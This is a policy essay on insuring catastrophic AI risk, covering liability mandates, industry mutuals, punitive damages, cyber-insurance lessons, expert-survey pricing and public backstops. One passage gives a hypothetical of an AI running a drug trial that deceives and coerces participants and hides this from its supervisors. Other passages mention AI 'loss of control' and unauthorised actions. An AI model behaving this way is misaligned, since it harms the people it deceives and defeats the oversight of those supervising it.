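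The nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

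A mutual of AI developers would be much smaller, however. Suppose four developers each pay it $150 million a year, and one of them causes a $2 billion loss at the end of the first year. The mutual would have $600 million. Without reinsurance, it would have to collect another $350 million from each member, including the three that didn't cause the loss. This might encourage members to watch one another closely, but it would spread the loss across only four companies.

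Nuclear utilities also mostly served different regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. They might not want a rival's engineers to inspect an unreleased model, and three members could use the mutual's premiums to hold back a fourth. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that federal law already shields insurers from much antitrust law but would not let the mutual arbitrarily exclude an AI company. That limit would prevent an outright refusal, but a very high premium could be harder to challenge because nobody would know the correct price.

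If developers don't form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers together provide cover that the ordinary market won't sell. He expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and invest less in preventing losses. In the 2025 article, the mandate creates the demand that leads to a mutual or pool. By January 2026, he was suggesting that the government first encourage a voluntary mutual and turn to a mandate and a compulsory pool only if that failed.

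### Punitive damages for near-misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the same problem but rejects a cap on liability. A court can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or brings down the legal system. Weil would therefore make developers pay when a smaller accident reveals that they had risked such a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. He would add $20 million of punitive damages to each participant's $100,000, so that the system's developers and users together pay for the risk as well as the harm.

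The award matches the risk only if every such system ends up in court. If only one in four dangerous systems caused a visible accident first, a developer would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court would have to award $8 billion, which a smaller developer might not be able to pay either. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings. It could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does nothing to prevent large ones.

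Weil would support these damages with compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would need a policy, or enough money from investors to insure itself, before it could deploy the model. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* extends the idea to training and suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Some American states restrict insurance for punitive damages, so legislators would have to decide whether the compulsory policy could cover them.

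Trout made four objections to the plan in 2024. It would stretch the law of punitive damages in a way that might violate the Constitution. Courts might struggle to find small accidents related to catastrophic risks, and their estimates of those risks would vary widely. Developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their models safer.

Weil accepts that the first objection is serious. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm, as in his example, where the ratio is 200 to 1. He answers concerns about estimates by arguing that regulators have to guess at the same risks before seeing how the system fails. This is a fair answer, but a regulator can revise a bad rule, whereas a jury decides one case and the next jury may disagree.

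### What cyber insurers did

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but security barely improved.

Most insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Since insurers couldn't easily check the answers, most of them set premiums by revenue and industry, so improving security barely changed what a company paid. In Shavell's model, customers have no financial reason to take care if they are fully insured and the insurer can't observe how careful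 they are.

Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that the lawyers whom insurers provide after a cyberattack sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because victims could use it in court. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

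Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do worse. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who can test a frontier model. Insurers that ask too many questions may also lose customers to less demanding competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff propose that regulators instead require developers to report incidents, run tests and undergo audits. They note that Congress passed a general law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure only in 2022, after years of hoping that insurers would collect the data.

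Trout replied that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and require certain security measures before selling a policy. He also thinks AI is easier to study than nuclear power was at first, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it responds but can't test a reactor by melting it down.

Trout also cites cyber insurers' profits. He reports that in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers' losses came to 32.4% of their premiums, below the typical target of 40% to 60%. Even the worst-hit specialist insurers rarely lost more than about 130% of their premiums, and they usually recovered within a year or two.

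These figures show that insurers can protect themselves, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute, but not that their customers became safer. Insurers can stay profitable by raising premiums after a bad year, as they did with ransomware, but that won't work for a catastrophe that exhausts a $2 billion policy.

Trout's better argument is that even crudely priced insurance can discourage dangerous activity. If a developer's premium doubles when the use of its models doubles, it has a reason to grow more slowly, even if nobody rewards it for being careful. But he also describes developers as racing for a market that could soon be worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, so a premium of $120 million to $200 million seems unlikely to slow them much.

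Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than their papers' titles suggest. They mainly describe competing insurers that sell modest policies to many customers, which is roughly what Trout expects from a broad mandate. His narrow mandate would create one specialised insurer with few customers and a lot to lose. Cyber insurance is good evidence against a broad mandate but much weaker evidence against a narrow one, which nobody has tried for AI.

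### Proving that AI caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still prove that a particular developer's model caused their losses. After a reactor accident, everyone knows which plant released the radiation. But if criminals use AI to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

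This weakens the effect of insurance on safety. Suppose a model is expected to cause $50 million of harm a year, but victims can trace only a fifth of it to the developer. The insurer expects to pay $10 million and sets the premium accordingly. A safety measure that costs $15 million and halves the harm would prevent $25 million of harm but save the insurer only $5 million. Rules that require developers to keep records and report incidents would help victims trace harm, so the transparency that Schwarcz and Wolff want would also make Trout's mandate work better.

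Compulsory insurance is also harder to apply across national borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court may hold the company liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. An American mandate might also fail to make foreign developers insure, unless it made insurance a condition of selling to Americans.

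### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or change the model. The developer can't see how people use their copies and can't switch those copies off. Under Trout's exclusive liability, the developer could owe damages for harm caused by a version that a stranger had altered to remove its safeguards. An insurer would have to price every possible use of the model by people it could never inspect.

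Annual policies fit this risk badly because copies of a published model can outlast the developer's insurance. If a developer publishes a model in 2026 and terrorists use it in 2031, the developer may have closed or stopped paying for insurance by then. A law could require developers to buy several years of cover before publishing, though insurers rarely want to commit for that long to a new technology.

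Weil thinks courts could hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models. But if foreign developers learned from the model, and the extra competition led OpenAI to release something dangerous, no court would blame Meta. He concludes that governments may need to regulate open models directly. That seems right to me, since an insurer's main tools are inspection and the threat of withdrawing cover, and neither works once the model is public.

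### Small developers and the power to halt

A premium of $120 million a year would put many small companies out of business. Trout's mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and he suggests that if it were extended to smaller ones, the required cover could rise with their activity. A developer with a tenth of a frontier developer's activity might need a $200 million policy, costing $12 million to $20 million a year.

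Activity is a poor measure of danger, though, because one user could cause a catastrophe with a capable model that has few other customers. Weil avoids this problem by tying the requirement to dangerous capabilities, but a small developer might then have to buy as much cover as a large one. Weil's approach also lets rich developers insure themselves. Trout would ban the captive insurers that many of them would use, partly because smaller competitors couldn't do the same.

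Either mandate could give insurers the power to stop a developer from operating. Weil accepts this, because an insurer's refusal may mean that the model is too dangerous to deploy. But insurers also withdraw for reasons that have little to do with the customer, as they did from terrorism cover after September 11. A developer with a one-year policy might lose its cover because of a competitor's accident. CSIS argues that many American businesses are already effectively unable to do anything they can't insure.

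American space-launch and nuclear laws limit insurers' power by requiring no more cover than the market will sell. An AI law could similarly require $2 billion or the most available, whichever is less. On Trout's figures, that would mean about $500 million at first. But developers would have no reason to help the market grow, since they would have to pay for more cover as it became available. Trout's compulsory pool avoids this problem by making insurers supply the cover, but someone would have to set the price.

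### Laws and bills

The European Parliament came closest to a general mandate. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims but would not have required insurance. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, and the Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The EU did revise its general law on defective products.

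American states have mostly chosen to require transparency from AI developers. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable for some harms. The law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 similar to earlier ones in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*).

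Legislators who want to go further have generally tried to make it easier to sue. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) identified trends in areas such as sexual deepfakes, AI companions and healthcare, but no trend toward a duty to insure. One of the many bills pending around the world may still contain such a duty. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would help people sue AI developers, and a leading Senate Democrat published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

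Insurance can change what developers do only if they are liable for the harm they cause. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI as their authors' own views criticised the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) for suggesting that insurance could make companies bear the cost of their harm without liability. If victims can't sue a developer, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and so no reason to inspect the developer.

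The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Where several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) takes a similar approach under product liability law. This approach would give victims a better chance of being paid than Trout's exclusive liability, but each developer's insurer might have to pay for another company's mistake. Insurers would probably spread their limited money across several policies, as they would have for reactors without channelling.

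An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026 would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to cause at least $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Developers would then have little reason to buy the catastrophe cover that Trout wants to make compulsory, because they would rarely owe anything for a catastrophe.

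## Could a public backstop cover AI catastrophes

A law that shields AI developers from lawsuits leaves victims to bear their own losses, unless a public backstop pays them. As of late October 2026, neither the US government nor any leading developer appears to have formally proposed a backstop for AI, but researchers have published several designs.

### How the designs differ

CSIS proposes a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay first, charges on the whole industry would pay next, and public money would cover losses above that. CSIS wants the government to collect data on AI incidents first, because Congress couldn't otherwise tell how large the layers should be.

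Trout and colleagues sketch a similar tower, adding an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds. CSIS credits them with suggesting a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These figures are placeholders at best, because Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their AI tower illustrative and give $500 million and about $13 billion as the lower layers of the nuclear system. Both papers describe a government layer on top of the nuclear system, but large commercial reactors lost that layer in 1982. An AI backstop built to their description would therefore be more generous than current nuclear law.

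Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) also starts from Price-Anderson and adds a pricing model and government oversight. Its examples of risky AI include self-driving vehicles and health care risk management tools. This scope is wider than catastrophes caused by frontier models, and it includes accidents that private insurers could probably cover without public help.

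*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, without public money. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from American state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

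In 2024, Trout proposed a compulsory government indemnity. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and the government would cover disasters too large to insure.

| | CSIS | Trout and colleagues | Friedman | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defined model failure, a loss threshold and an official decision | Losses beyond private capacity | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay | Disasters too large to insure |
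| First loss | Private insurance | Private insurance | The responsible developer | Not specified |
| Industry layer | Charges after a loss | A mutual, perhaps with catastrophe bonds | The other developers, in proportion to risk | None |
| Public layer | Above the industry's money | Above the industry's money | None | Government indemnity |
| Price of public cover | Not set | Possible contributions from developers | None needed | A fee for each training run |
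| Conditions | Incident data first | Possible security and disclosure rules | Developers choose their own precautions | Developers must take part in a risk survey |

The designs would divide the same loss differently. Suppose one of six developers causes $100 billion of harm and has $50 billion to lose. Under Friedman's plan, it would pay the whole $50 billion, and the other five would pay $10 billion each if they were equally risky. Under a nuclear-style tower with $500 million of insurance and a $15 billion industry pool, the insurance would pay out first, the six developers would then pay $2.5 billion each, and the government would pay the remaining $84.5 billion. The developer that caused the disaster would pay 5% of what it would under Friedman's plan, unless the law let the government recover more from it afterwards.

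Friedman's plan keeps the responsible developer's incentive to be careful because nobody else pays until that developer's money has run out. But he worries that bankruptcy could put its models and staff in the hands of a less careful company, or stop safety research that others need. He therefore considers having the others pay sooner, for example after a fixed sum, with the responsible developer repaying them over time.

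Someone must also check that developers meet any conditions on public cover. CSIS favours government-licensed private inspectors, an idea developed by Fathom, the non-profit that paid for CSIS's research. Connecticut has authorised its consumer protection department to license up to five such inspectors from July 2027, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would make large frontier developers hire one and repeat the review every six months. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that, unlike the rating agencies, these inspectors could lose their licences, and that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This answers only part of the objection, because inspectors would still want to keep developers as customers.

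### Setting a fee by surveying experts

A government that charged for AI cover would need to know how likely a catastrophe was. It has no claims data, and the developers, who know most about their models, would pay less if they understated the danger. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004 that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check whether they are correct.

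It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster within a year.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer.
3. The agency compares the actual share for each answer with the average predicted share. An answer scores well if it is more common than the panel predicted. The score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the average prediction (a geometric mean).
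4. The agency adds a second score for the accuracy of the expert's prediction, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.
5. The agency pays each expert according to the total.

This rewards honesty because each person's opinion is evidence of what others think. Suppose a large panel knows that two situations are equally likely. In the first, the evidence of danger is strong and 60% of experts privately believe the answer is yes. In the second, the evidence is weak and only 20% do.

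An expert who believes the answer is yes will think the first situation is 75% likely and predict that half the panel will say yes. An expert who believes the answer is no will think the first situation is 33% likely and predict that a third will say yes. If everyone reports honestly, their answers get these scores.

| | Evidence is strong | Evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answering yes | 0.34 | −0.59 |
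| Score for answering no | −0.34 | 0.24 |

The expert who believes yes expects to score 0.11 for answering yes and −0.19 for answering no. The expert who believes no expects to score 0.05 for answering no and −0.28 for answering yes. Each does best by answering truthfully, provided that enough of the other experts do too.

That condition makes the method vulnerable to collusion. If the whole panel agrees to answer no and to predict that everyone will answer no, every member gets zero on both scores. If the two scores count equally, the average total is also zero when everyone is honest, so the panel as a whole loses nothing by lying, and the developers pay a lower fee.

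Smaller groups can also change the result. Suppose the fee is the panel's average estimate of the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the disaster's $100 billion cost. If all 100 members honestly say 1%, the fee is $1 billion. If six developers on the panel say 0.1% instead, the fee falls to $946 million. If another 40 members with ties to the developers also say 0.1%, it falls to $586 million.

Trout would therefore give most places on the panel to independent experts, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. He would also ban members from polling one another before the official survey, because if everyone already knew how the panel would answer, no answer could be more common than expected. But many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one or depend on one for research money, so independent experts might be hard to find.

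The agency could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, so that understating the risk would help only its rivals. Trout expects this to break up any agreement among developers, because each would gain by raising the others' fees. However, a developer could also exaggerate the danger to hurt its rivals.

Premiums for American reactors in 1981 implied far more accidents than have happened since. An expert panel could make a similar mistake about AI, even if its members answered honestly. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

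His fee may also give developers little reason to take more care. He criticises the old federal fee for nuclear indemnity because it depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an owner couldn't reduce the fee by running the plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient training methods. Unless the experts also rated each developer's precautions, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large training runs.

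### Could six developers pay?

The nuclear industry's shared layer would raise about $15 billion by charging up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Raising the same sum from six AI developers would mean charging each one $2.5 billion, about 16 times the charge per reactor.

The largest developers could probably afford that in an ordinary year. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion article that cites press reports. But a valuation isn't cash, and the article also says that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Anthropic would therefore owe roughly $41 billion a year even if customers stopped buying.

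A small pool also depends heavily on each member. The table shows how much money would be left if some of them couldn't pay.

| Number unable to pay | Six developers | 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| One | $12.5 billion | $14.9 billion |
| Three | $7.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Five | $2.5 billion | $14.2 billion |

A worse problem is that several developers might fail at once. Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance of being unable to pay after a disaster. The chance that none can pay is one in a million if their finances are independent, but 10% if a single market collapse would ruin them all. The pool would collect $13.5 billion on average in either case.

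An AI disaster could easily cause such a collapse. Developers use similar methods and sell to many of the same customers, so a serious flaw in one model would raise doubts about the others. Regulators might suspend them all. Trout and colleagues warn that investors could suddenly lose confidence, and note that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on large American shares since ChatGPT's launch. Insurers own shares too, so the first layer of the tower could weaken at the same time as the second.

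A mutual wouldn't remove this risk, because its members would be the same few companies, but it might make a disaster less likely. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues, much as Trout does, that developers with their own money at stake would police one another. Dattani also works for AIUC.

The safest remedy is to collect the money beforehand and keep it in assets unrelated to AI, such as government bonds. Six developers could build a $15 billion fund in five years by paying $500 million each a year. If a disaster came in the second year, the government could lend the fund the shortfall and collect repayment later, as Japan did after Fukushima. Taxpayers would then bear the risk that the developers never recovered.

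Catastrophe bonds have the same advantage, because investors hand over their money before any disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds for AI disasters, structured to reward better safety standards. Trout and colleagues are more cautious, because setting aside the full amount in advance makes catastrophe bonds expensive and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also need someone to assess the developers' models, so the bonds couldn't replace inspection.

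### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

After the NotPetya attack, Merck and its insurers spent years in court over the meaning of a war exclusion. CSIS fears that a vague trigger for an AI backstop would lead to similar disputes throughout the backstop's first decade. It says the law should specify what kind of model failure and what size of loss trigger the backstop, and which official decides, but it doesn't propose wording.

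A bill that Anthropic has been promoting uses some of these definitions for a different purpose, to decide when a court could block a model's release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the court could do so if the model risked causing $1 billion of damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI.

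A backstop needs different rules, because it has to pay for harm that has already happened. The law might say:

1. A general-purpose AI model must have caused the harm or contributed substantially to it, through a fault, someone's misuse or the model's own unauthorised actions.
2. Losses from the same model or fault must exceed $5 billion within 180 days.
3. The Commerce Secretary, advised by a technical panel, must decide within 90 days, and may certify the event provisionally if the evidence is incomplete.
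4. The identity and motive of any attacker don't matter.
5. Certification releases money for victims but doesn't decide whether a developer must repay it.

Suppose criminals steal a developer's model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down hospital payment systems, causing $20 billion of losses. The event qualifies if investigators can show that the model contributed substantially. But the thieves ran it on their own computers, so the developer has no record of what it did. They might also have managed the attack without it, using a free model that anyone can download.

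A stricter test that covered only harm impossible without the stolen model would probably leave these victims unpaid. But if most hackers soon use AI, the looser wording will turn a backstop for AI catastrophes into a general backstop for cyberattacks, which Congress has not agreed to create.

Suppose a developer issues a faulty update that makes its model send payments to the wrong accounts at 40,000 companies. Each company loses $300,000, for a total of $12 billion. The cause is easy to prove because the developer has logs, and the losses are well above the threshold. But the event would fit Anthropic's three categories only if the mistake counted as a loss of control.

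The result also depends on what counts as a loss. If each company's contract limited damages to the $100,000 it had paid the developer over the past year, the developer would owe only $4 billion. That is below the $5 billion threshold, so a backstop that covered only legal liabilities would not pay. A backstop that covered all losses would pay companies for a risk they had agreed to bear, so they would have less reason to keep backups or check payments.

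In the last case, a foreign government uses AI to disable part of the American power grid, causing $60 billion in losses. Because the rule applies regardless of who the attacker is, victims wouldn't have to wait for the American government to blame anyone publicly. They would still need evidence that AI was involved, and intelligence agencies might refuse to release it. Provisional certification would let payments begin, but the American government would have to decide whether to recover the money if the evidence proved wrong.

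It would also be unfair to charge American developers for an attack that a foreign military carried out with its own model. Public money should probably replace the industry layer in that case, but the backstop would then be paying for an act of war, which most private insurance excludes. Congress might prefer to decide on such aid separately.

The rule therefore works best for the faulty update, where public help is hardest to justify. In the other two cases, investigators would need to identify the model, which might take more than 90 days.

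### Should governments act before a disaster?

Supporters of early action cite the September 11 attacks. Trout and colleagues put the total economic cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for destroyed property and lost lives. They attribute most of the cost to fear and changed behaviour, made worse by insurers' withdrawal. An existing backstop could have kept insurance available, though it couldn't have made people willing to fly.

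A government also has more power to set terms before a disaster than after one. It can require better security, more disclosure and a fee in return for a backstop. Congress asked insurers for no fee when it created a backstop for terrorism insurance after September 11. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of frontier models, which no private company could run.

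Supporters can also argue, as they do for other backstops, that the public would end up paying anyway. This is a stronger reason to set terms in advance than to promise a large sum. A law could create a victims' fund, a certification process and charges on developers without committing public money.

CSIS wants to gather data first. Companies would voluntarily report ordinary incidents to an anonymous database, modelled on one that pilots use to report near-misses, and the law would require them to report severe ones. State regulators would also map which AI losses businesses can no longer insure. These data would help insurers price common errors, but Congress would learn much less from them about a catastrophe that has never happened. If Congress waits for good data on the top layer of losses, it could end up not acting until after a disaster.

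Others doubt that the problem is serious enough to need a new programme. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, according to CSIS. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. That is wrong because a guarantee has a cost even if nobody claims on it, as with the terrorism guarantee.

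The subsidy could be large. Suppose the government covers losses between $15 billion and $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.5% chance of a disaster that uses up all $85 billion of that coverage. The government's expected payments would be $425 million a year. A private insurer that wanted an 8% return on the money at risk would charge about $6.7 billion a year. If the government charged no fee, six developers would share an annual benefit worth between those two figures, although some of them are among the most valuable companies in the world.

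The government could charge the companies the backstop protects. But nobody knows the right price, and a government that wanted its AI industry to grow would be tempted to set a low one. Even a fee that was too low might be worth having, because it would at least remind Congress that the backstop has a cost.

A backstop might also encourage developers to race. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a developer $500 million but add a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer should wait. If it could lose $60 billion in a disaster, its own expected loss is $600 million, and it waits. If the law limits what it owes to $2.5 billion, its expected loss is only $25 million, and it releases the model early.

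The danger comes from limiting the developer's liability, not from paying victims. A government could pay victims quickly and then recover as much as it could from the developer, which would leave the developer's incentives unchanged. Developers would gain less from such a backstop, so they might not support it. They might also persuade a future government to forgive the debt, especially if a foreign rival seemed likely to benefit from their collapse.

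The last objection is that the government may never withdraw the backstop. Trout suggests an expiry date or a private share that grows over time. The second approach worked for nuclear power because each new reactor added a payer. AI may not gain many new frontier developers, so the law would have to raise each developer's contribution as its revenue grew. An expiry date alone looks weaker, since Congress has kept renewing the terrorism programme.

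American officials have so far talked more about liability than about backstops. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies were asking for an exemption and that the government should not give them a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for much less, a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety together, though OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability.

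Bessent's position rules out a cap like the one in American nuclear law, but not a fund that pays victims and then makes the developer repay it. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reported that some industry officials had called for a federal liability backstop, but it didn't name them or describe what they wanted. Congress seems unlikely to settle the matter soon, since Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* judged in October that none of the competing AI proposals was likely to advance in the near term.

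### Losses that nobody can pay

Insurance can't work if nobody escapes the loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States, about a third of what the country produces in a year. A government could borrow or tax to compensate for an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale, but most of the money would come from the people it was trying to help. Payments could still protect the worst-hit families.

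Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against it, just as a small company is judgment-proof against a large accident. A developer has no reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster it expects to kill everyone, however large its insurance policy. Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring smaller disasters with related causes might help prevent it.

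A fee for each training run, paid before any catastrophe, gives a developer a reason to train fewer dangerous models even if no court will ever hear a claim. The Common Dreams article overlooks such fees when it concludes that only regulation in advance can work, through licensing, independent tests and the power to stop a developer.

The fees could also pay for safety research. Trout proposes that the government add to developers' contributions using quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many supporters. The total for each project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If six developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $36 million, including $30 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $6 million, the government would add nothing. A developer could cheat by splitting its money among partners who pretended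 to be independent, so the formula needs safeguards against collusion.

Setting the fee is much harder when the possible loss is extinction. Valuing each of about 340 million American lives at $10 million gives a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, without counting people abroad or future generations. If a training run had a one in a million chance of causing that loss, the fee would be $3.4 billion. At one in 10,000, it would be $340 billion, which no developer could pay. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by more than this factor of 100, so the survey result would in effect determine whether anyone could train the model. A government that charged such a fee would be deciding whether to license the model, and it would do better to make that decision openly.
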